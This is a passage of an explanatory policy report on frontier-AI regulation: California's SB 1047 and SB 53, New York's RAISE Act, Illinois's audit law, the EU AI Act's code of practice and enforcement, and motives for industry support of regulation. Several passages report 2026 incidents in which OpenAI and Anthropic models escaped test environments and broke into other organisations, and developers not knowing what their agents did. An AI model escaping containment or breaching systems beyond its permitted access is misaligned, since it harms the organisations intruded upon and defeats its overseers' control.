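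The attorney general could also sue for damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. That comparison could have worked against the race described earlier, because a developer with weaker precautions than its rivals would have been easier to sue. One company's caution would therefore have put some legal pressure on the others. But if every developer had been equally careless, the comparison would have protected them all.

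### The August 2024 amendments

The bill was stricter in some ways before August. A draft included in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final text required audits from 2026, but auditors could no longer delay a release.

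On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that its own policy had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product. It wanted each developer to write its own protocol, with the state stepping in only if the developer failed to publish or follow that protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

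This is a reasonable way to regulate a field without settled methods, and it gives companies a reason to look for precautions that work rather than ones that satisfy an inspector. But the threat of a lawsuit is least effective against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has, as Askell and colleagues pointed out in their work on competition between AI developers.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes, many of which closely match Anthropic's letter. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, dropped penalties for perjury and removed an unrelated rule on uniform pricing for computing. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and made the quality of a company's protocol a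 factor in judging whether it had taken such care. They also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Developers would publish redacted protocols and send copies to the attorney general, instead of filing full versions with the Division.

Anthropic got only part of what it wanted on enforcement. Legislators moved the Division's main powers to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which would also write binding rules for auditors. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. They also kept the requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model, and broad whistleblower protection that applied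 to contractors and to warnings about models the bill did not otherwise cover.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own version. Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general might overreach, though he thought a company like Anthropic could manage the burden. He did not endorse the bill or ask Newsom to sign it, which fits Anthropic's statement in July that only some of its requests had been met.

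Amodei agreed with OpenAI that the federal government was in theory the better regulator. OpenAI opposed the bill partly because it wanted Congress to decide, but Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law.

### The opposition and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate passed it 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

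OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in the letters discussed earlier. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who expected the bill to hurt smaller developers most, opposed it too.

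Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, supported the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names three advocacy groups as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Some AI start-ups also supported it, so the industry was not united even then.

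Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that its strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not people used the system in a high-risk setting.

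Taken literally, Newsom's first complaint is an argument for covering more models. But the law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold and placed most of its duties only on companies with high revenue. It did not address the gap he had identified, though it required much less of the companies it covered. This suggests that he cared more about how demanding the duties were than his veto message implied, or that a year of study changed his mind about which models to cover.

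### SB 53 and published frameworks

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to study the question. Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, was one of its three leaders and so helped shape the bill that replaced it. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which passed the Senate 37 to 0.

The largest change was that SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be. It contains no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no general duty of reasonable care. A large developer must instead publish and follow its own framework, which it may rewrite. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standard for the framework's contents.

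Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries cover unreleased models, which a report published on release day would miss. A developer that crosses the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents, but otherwise only has to publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

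#### What legislators cut from SB 53

SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The committee's analysis lists the changes, most of which legislators made to meet objections:

- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if someone was hurt.
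- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which leaves out outside testers and auditors.
- A false statement about risk no longer counts as a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.
- Cities and counties may not pass their own frontier model rules.

Removing audits went against the working group's emphasis on the value of independent evaluation. Without audits, the state depends mostly on employees and outside researchers to find out whether a company is following its own framework.

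Even after these cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The trade groups said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident. That argument is weak because the bill lets a developer report what it knows and amend the report later. The groups also worried that hackers might steal risk summaries from a state office, which is a more serious concern because the summaries could describe weaknesses in unreleased models.

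The groups' best argument was that a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had also warned against thresholds based on the developer rather than the model. But Li and the US Chamber had attacked SB 1047 for burdening small companies, and legislators can hardly exempt small developers and still cover every dangerous model. As a compromise, SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them.

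#### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In its letter to the committee, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did, and that without it developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

The new bill matched much of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, so Anthropic could support it without changing its position much. The bill lets companies decide what goes into their frameworks, creates no Frontier Model Division, does not require cloud companies to identify customers, leaves contractors out of its whistleblower rules and sets a 15-day reporting deadline.

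SB 53 lacks the shared liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic called the core of its proposal in July 2024. A month later, Anthropic warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and risk little beyond public disapproval. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own plan, but not for having a weak one. A company can reasonably support a law with half of what it wants when the alternative is nothing, but the liability that legislators left out would have cost Anthropic the most after a disaster.

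#### OpenAI's request for equivalence

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or had entered a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it had agreed to let the federal government test its models. It also wanted California to exempt smaller developers.

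Part of this request is sensible. A federal agency can test a model with classified information that California does not have, and writing the same report for several governments does not make anyone safer. But Lehane asked California to count signing a federal agreement as compliance, so the state would have had no violation to pursue if a company signed and then tested its models poorly. Rules that are equivalent on paper may also leave a state's residents with no one to complain to.

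SB 53 as passed contains a narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own if they are at least as strict. The European code does not qualify, and signing an agreement is not enough.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites Politico as saying that neither did so publicly, while Government Technology counts both among its most vocal opponents. OpenAI's letter helps explain the disagreement. It never mentions SB 53 by number or asks for a veto, but the exemption it proposed would have freed OpenAI from most of the bill. Fortune (2025) reports that after the signing, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called the law "a positive step".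 These statements came too late to affect the outcome, so they are much weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's letter.

Google, OpenAI and Meta are not on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, is on the list of groups that wanted further amendments.

### New York, Illinois and a market for auditors

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The act was stricter than SB 53 on several points. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical incident, and whistleblower protection would have covered contractors as well as employees. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model with $100 million in computing costs. Unlike SB 53, the act did not require a transparency report for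 each released model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version cut both maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline and gave oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect in January 2027. The super PAC Leading the Future later spent heavily against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, even though these concessions had removed much of what made the act unusual.

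Illinois then brought back the yearly outside audits that California had dropped. Under SB 315, they begin in January 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required but two years earlier than the date legislators deleted from SB 53.

OpenAI did not object. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described independent audits as one of three core elements that states should adopt, along with published frameworks and incident reports. He called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws that together amount to a national standard. But he argued that states should not go further and carry out highly technical reviews or manage national security risks, because federal experts have the staff and the access to classified systems. That fairly describes what states lack, but no federal body had the power to require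 such reviews when he wrote, so for the time being his limits would have left that work to voluntary arrangements.

In California, Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent bodies that assess AI, and AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors, in September 2026. The first draft of SB 813 let a developer submit a model to a state-recognised private organisation and use the resulting certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. The first draft of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Both drafts regulated the assessors but did not require developers to hire one.

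Stanciuc reports that OpenAI supported California bills on independent evaluation and auditor standards that month. Recognising auditors does little if careless developers can ignore them, so it becomes more useful once another law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois's will. Recognition also matters because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may otherwise look for a lenient one.

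### Two readings of the sequence

The table sets out the main laws and who took which side. The fines are the maximum for developers.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum fine | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Take reasonable care, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk, undergo yearly audits | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Anthropic: benefits likely exceed costs. OpenAI and the US Chamber: against. Google and Meta: letters of concern |
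| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow one's own framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Anthropic: for. OpenAI: asked for other regimes to count, welcomed the law once signed. Meta: welcomed it once signed. CCIA (members include Google and Meta), TechNet and the California Chamber: against unless amended |
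| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million as first passed; $1 million, then $3 million as amended | OpenAI: praised it in 2026. Leading the Future: campaigned against its sponsor |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI: praised it in 2026 |

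One explanation is that companies accept rules once the rules codify what they already do. SB 53 fits this well. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments, and Anthropic made much the same argument in its letter. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

But SB 1047 also built on existing practice. Anthropic noted in 2024 that the required protocols resembled the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such documents. OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected to the bill, which would have let auditors, the attorney general and courts judge whether companies' safety plans were good enough. A better version of this explanation is that companies accept a duty to do what they already do as long as they can judge for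 themselves how well they do it.

Even that version is partly circular, because SB 53 ended up close to existing practice after legislators removed what the companies did not already do, partly in response to their objections. The cuts won the companies' acceptance, but that does not mean the companies had been willing all along. The explanation also does not account for the trade groups, which continued to oppose SB 53 after the cuts.

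The state laws that passed have grown stricter, which partly supports the other explanation, that states tightened them in spite of the companies. California required published frameworks in 2025, New York added a shorter deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and Illinois added audits. But the three bills whose drafts can be compared, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, all became weaker before reaching their final form. No state has enacted anything like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. For a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047's maximum fine was 100 times SB 53's.

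OpenAI praised the audit requirement in 2026, so "in spite of the companies" also describes that year poorly. The praise came soon after Illinois acted and may partly reflect a wish to be on good terms with the law's supporters. But OpenAI could have stayed silent, and by recommending audits to other states it made new audit laws slightly more likely.

The sequence looks most like bargaining. Companies can usually weaken a bill, but they have not been able to stop states from legislating. Each law becomes the starting point for the next state, so companies have a reason to resist even a mild law and legislators have a reason to pass one. A state bill that lets an official judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate would be a good test of the idea that companies accept only what leaves them in control. If OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill before the vote, that idea would look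 wrong.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 there was little enforcement to judge. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, the RAISE Act had not taken effect and Illinois's first audits were more than a year away.

Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how well the law is working. California Legislature documents show that incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' disclosures are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of incidents by January 2027, but the summary will combine them and leave out the companies' names. The public would be able to see a lawsuit but might never learn of a private warning to a developer. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office does not have to review these reports.

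SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own, or a critical failure of its technical controls, within 72 hours if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, in which models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, plausibly meets that description. SB 53's narrower definition, described earlier, might not cover such a breach, in which case a company could legally leave it unreported.

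## Europe: signing a code when the law already binds

The European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers passed in 2024, lets officials take a frontier model off the market. No American state has enacted a law that does this. The Act applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, so a Chinese developer selling there has the same duties as an American one.

Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and report serious incidents.

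The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year. The companies had to decide whether to sign a code of practice just before the duties took effect.

### How the code works

The Act sets out what providers must achieve but gives little detail on how. To supply that detail, thirteen independent experts wrote a code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with systemic-risk models. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

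Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

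Invented numbers show why refusing to sign is unattractive when the Act already binds. Suppose the Act's duties cost a developer €20 million a year however it meets them. Following the code's extra detail adds €2 million, while designing another method and defending it to officials adds €5 million. The developer pays €22 million if it signs and €25 million if it refuses, so it signs, even if it would pay €15 million to be rid of the Act. Without the Act, refusing would cost nothing, so the developer would probably not sign.

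A signature is therefore evidence that a company finds the code the cheaper way to comply, but very little evidence that it likes the law. A company might still refuse to sign if it has a cheaper method that it thinks officials will accept, or if it does not want to give them such a detailed standard to judge it by.

### Lobbying over the Act and the code

OpenAI tried to influence the Act before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the Commission's records. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. It was mainly worried about the Act's "high-risk" category, which brings strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 gave OpenAI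 much of what it wanted:

| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What Parliament's 2023 text did |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Dropped wording to that effect and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work | Left the amendment out |
| Exempt modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exempted systems that merely assist human decisions |

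"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Some of OpenAI's requests were sensible. A teacher who checks exam questions drafted by a chatbot is still in charge of the exam, and OpenAI had good reason to want to make safety updates to a system without waiting for a long official assessment.

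The lobbying looks worse because Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. That month he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. The two positions are compatible, since he wanted licences only for future systems. But a Commission official who knew about the 2022 meeting said OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like.

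In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, criticised the draft code as unworkable, and Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google, called it a step in the wrong direction. Google signed the final version anyway. Its earlier complaints may have been sincere, but a company that meant to sign and wanted better terms first would have said the same.

### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. The Commission's list later shrank to 21 full signatories. It still included these six companies, but did not include DeepSeek or other well-known Chinese developers.

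Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying it "supports AI safety". xAI considered the rest of the code harmful to innovation and the code's copyright rules excessive. It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but has to prove its compliance in some other way.

This choice is more informative than a signature on the whole code, because xAI could judge each chapter separately and rejected the ones that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Copyright rules may threaten a developer more directly than safety rules, since a clear account of its training data could help authors and publishers sue. So when a company complains about "AI regulation" in Europe, it may not be objecting mainly to safety rules.

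Meta did not sign any part of the code. Kaplan wrote in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Because Meta had released so many open-weight models, it had particular reason to fear rules on how a provider monitors a model after release. If the code did demand more than the Act, choosing to comply another way was reasonable. Meta was still bound by the Act's duties without signing.

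Companies that don't sign the code may also have less freedom than it seemed. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials now expect companies either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents AI providers, so he has seen how officials treat them, but his clients' interests may also influence his account. If he is right, the code has become a standard for everyone, and Meta's refusal mostly meant giving up the benefits of signing. That would also lend some support to the US administration's accusation that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

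### What the Omnibus delayed

In early July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, including its duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Mistral signed the code later that month. The two actions are consistent, since a company can prefer to have no duty and still choose the cheapest way to meet the one it has.

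The Commission proposed a partial delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
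|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Still 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
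| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay mostly helped companies that build AI into products or use it to make decisions about people. Frontier developers got no extra time to meet their duties on general-purpose models. This split is defensible because the high-risk rules affect many smaller firms, and small firms bore most of the cost of the EU's privacy law.

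It is unclear how much the companies' letter mattered. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and the bodies that check products against them were ready. Officials thus had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk rules, which did not apply to general-purpose models. The code for those models already existed.

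### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

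A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a violation. Even so, the European fine would not deter either firm in the earlier example. A firm that earns 50 would pay at most 1.5, but the penalty had to exceed 15 in one case and 28 in the other. If a third of the firm's sales were in Europe, losing that market would cost it about 17, which is enough to deter it in the first case but not the second. The power to remove a model is therefore a stronger threat than the fine, provided companies believe the Commission would use it.

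#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. The informal talks seem to have given cooperative companies an advantage, as the code was supposed to do.

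On 6 November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped tests and broke into other organisations. It asked how many incidents had happened and which ones had affected Europe. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

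Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Developers can't report incidents they have missed, however large the fine for not reporting them.

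The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information. It had not fined either company or found that either had broken the Act.

#### Whether the Act covers escapes from tests

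The Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product reaches the market. The models escaped during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Act applies, and four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have warned that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. Regnier told AFP that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

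The Commission has two plausible arguments. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and an agent inside another company's servers is clearly outside the laboratory. The Act also requires providers to assess risks that arise while they develop a systemic-risk model. But the developers did not intend a real-world test, and a court could decide that an accident does not turn a laboratory exercise into one. If the exemption applies, the Act would be weakest during development, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

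#### Whether the threat is credible

The AI Office has few people for this work. It had about 125 staff in October, according to the AFP report. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a total of 140 from earlier in the year, including 40 working on AI safety. In an open letter summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, researchers and campaigners warned that the strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computation a company used.

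Political pressure could also hold the Commission back. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A recall of an American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. But the Commission announced the Google fine despite earlier criticism from Washington, so companies can't safely assume it will always give way.

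The signatures of 2025 suggest that a binding law can get companies to accept detailed safety rules, even when they have criticised those rules and enforcement is a year away. But companies gave up little by signing, and the code offered rewards as well as the threat of a penalty. Some signatories may also have been doing much of what it required already. The code's effect on their conduct is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the safety chapter a year before their models broke into other organisations, and nobody knows how careful they would have been without it.

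The Commission has not ordered any company to withhold or change a profitable model. Such an order would be a much harder test of whether companies accept regulation. The planned proceedings may provide an easier test sooner. If OpenAI and Anthropic respond by arguing that the Act does not cover their testing, they will be accepting European oversight only for models already on sale.

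## Why some developers ask to be regulated

In Europe, developers were choosing the easiest way to obey a law that already bound them. But nobody had ordered Anthropic to draft a federal bill in 2026, or OpenAI to ask California to tighten a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, so those requests need a different explanation. The usual explanations predict different timing for a company's requests and different choices of rules, though people tend to pick among them according to how much they like the company.

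### Six explanations

The most flattering explanation is that a company's leaders believe their product could cause a catastrophe. Leaders who believe this would ask for rules when the evidence of danger grows, and accept terms that are hard on their own company. A less flattering explanation is that the company already pays for safeguards and wants its rivals to pay too, like the careful firm in the earlier two-firm example. Such a company would ask for little beyond the precautions it already takes.

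A firm can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large firm and several small ones all charge $10 for the same service. A rule adds $1 to the large firm's cost of each sale and $3 to the small firms'. If the small firms raise their price to $13, the large firm can do the same and keep an extra $2 on every sale. It gains unless the higher price drives away too many customers. The large firm doesn't have to bankrupt anyone, so this strategy is cheaper than selling at a loss to ruin a competitor.

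A company may also support a mild rule to prevent a stricter law or fifty different state laws. It may face pressure from staff who threaten to leave, customers who want reassurance before they buy, and investors who worry about lawsuits. A company that has just caused a public accident may need to show that it takes safety seriously.

| Explanation | When the company asks for rules | What it asks for |
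|---|---|---|
| Belief in the risk | When evidence of danger grows | Rules that bind it too and that it cannot easily loosen |
| Already bearing the cost | After it adopts safeguards | The same safeguards for everyone |
| Raising rivals' costs | When challengers get close | Duties that cost smaller firms more per sale, with few exemptions |
| Heading off other rules | When stricter or more varied laws look likely | A mild national law that overrides the others, or limits on liability |
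| Staff, customers and investors | After resignations or lost contracts, or before a sale of shares | Something visible, with less concern for detail |
| A damaging incident | Within weeks of the incident | Rules on that kind of incident |

A single accident can give a developer most of the other reasons to ask for regulation. It may frighten managers, make the company buy safeguards, anger its staff and push legislators towards stricter laws. So when a request follows an accident, its wording is usually better evidence of the developer's motive than its timing.

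### Bootleggers and Baptists

People with different motives can want the same rule. Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In parts of the American South, the law closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported this on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it removed their competition that day. A politician could give the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups.

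Bootleggers and Baptists both support Sunday closing laws for liquor stores, and neither group's support shows whether such a law is good or bad. But the two groups want different details. Baptists want the police to catch people who sell liquor on Sundays, which bootleggers oppose. In an AI bill, the equivalent details include who chooses the auditor and who can stop a release. A single company can also contain both kinds of supporter, if its researchers fear a catastrophe and its executives see a commercial advantage in the same rule.

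### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American chemical company, is the best-known example of a company that opposed regulation and later supported it. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed this, but in 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered limiting other uses in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to oppose this.

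In September 1986 the alliance, and then DuPont, endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s.

Part of the explanation is that DuPont, with its large research laboratories, could expect to do well in a market for CFC substitutes. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but wound down the search around 1981. Manufacturers would not pay several times as much for a replacement while CFCs were cheap and legal, so there was no market for one until governments limited CFCs.

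The company also had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline for deciding on new limits. A treaty would bind DuPont and its European competitors alike, but if the United States acted alone, DuPont would lose sales at home while those competitors carried on, much as they had after the aerosol ban.

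Historians disagree about which of these motives mattered most. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont expected to gain a competitive advantage from selling substitutes. Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubts that the company had made a breakthrough in substitutes and gives more weight to the science and the prospect of domestic regulation. The timing of DuPont's request for global limits, in 1986, fits both accounts.

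DuPont's next step is better evidence that scientific findings influenced it. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then there was a treaty and DuPont was developing substitutes, which made the decision much cheaper, but neither had changed in those three weeks. So the company may have acted mainly for commercial reasons in 1986 but because of the new findings in 1988.

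The comparison with AI is limited because DuPont depended much less on the product being regulated. CFCs brought in about 2% of its sales, and it could sell the same customers something else. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from the models they are asking governments to regulate.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, its plan for a federal law (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a report on catastrophic risks every six months. An outside evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about how large the risks were.

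Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". It said Congress should override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

Four months later, on 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. The table draws on the framework, two accounts of the draft (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*), and a public reply by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team.

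| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
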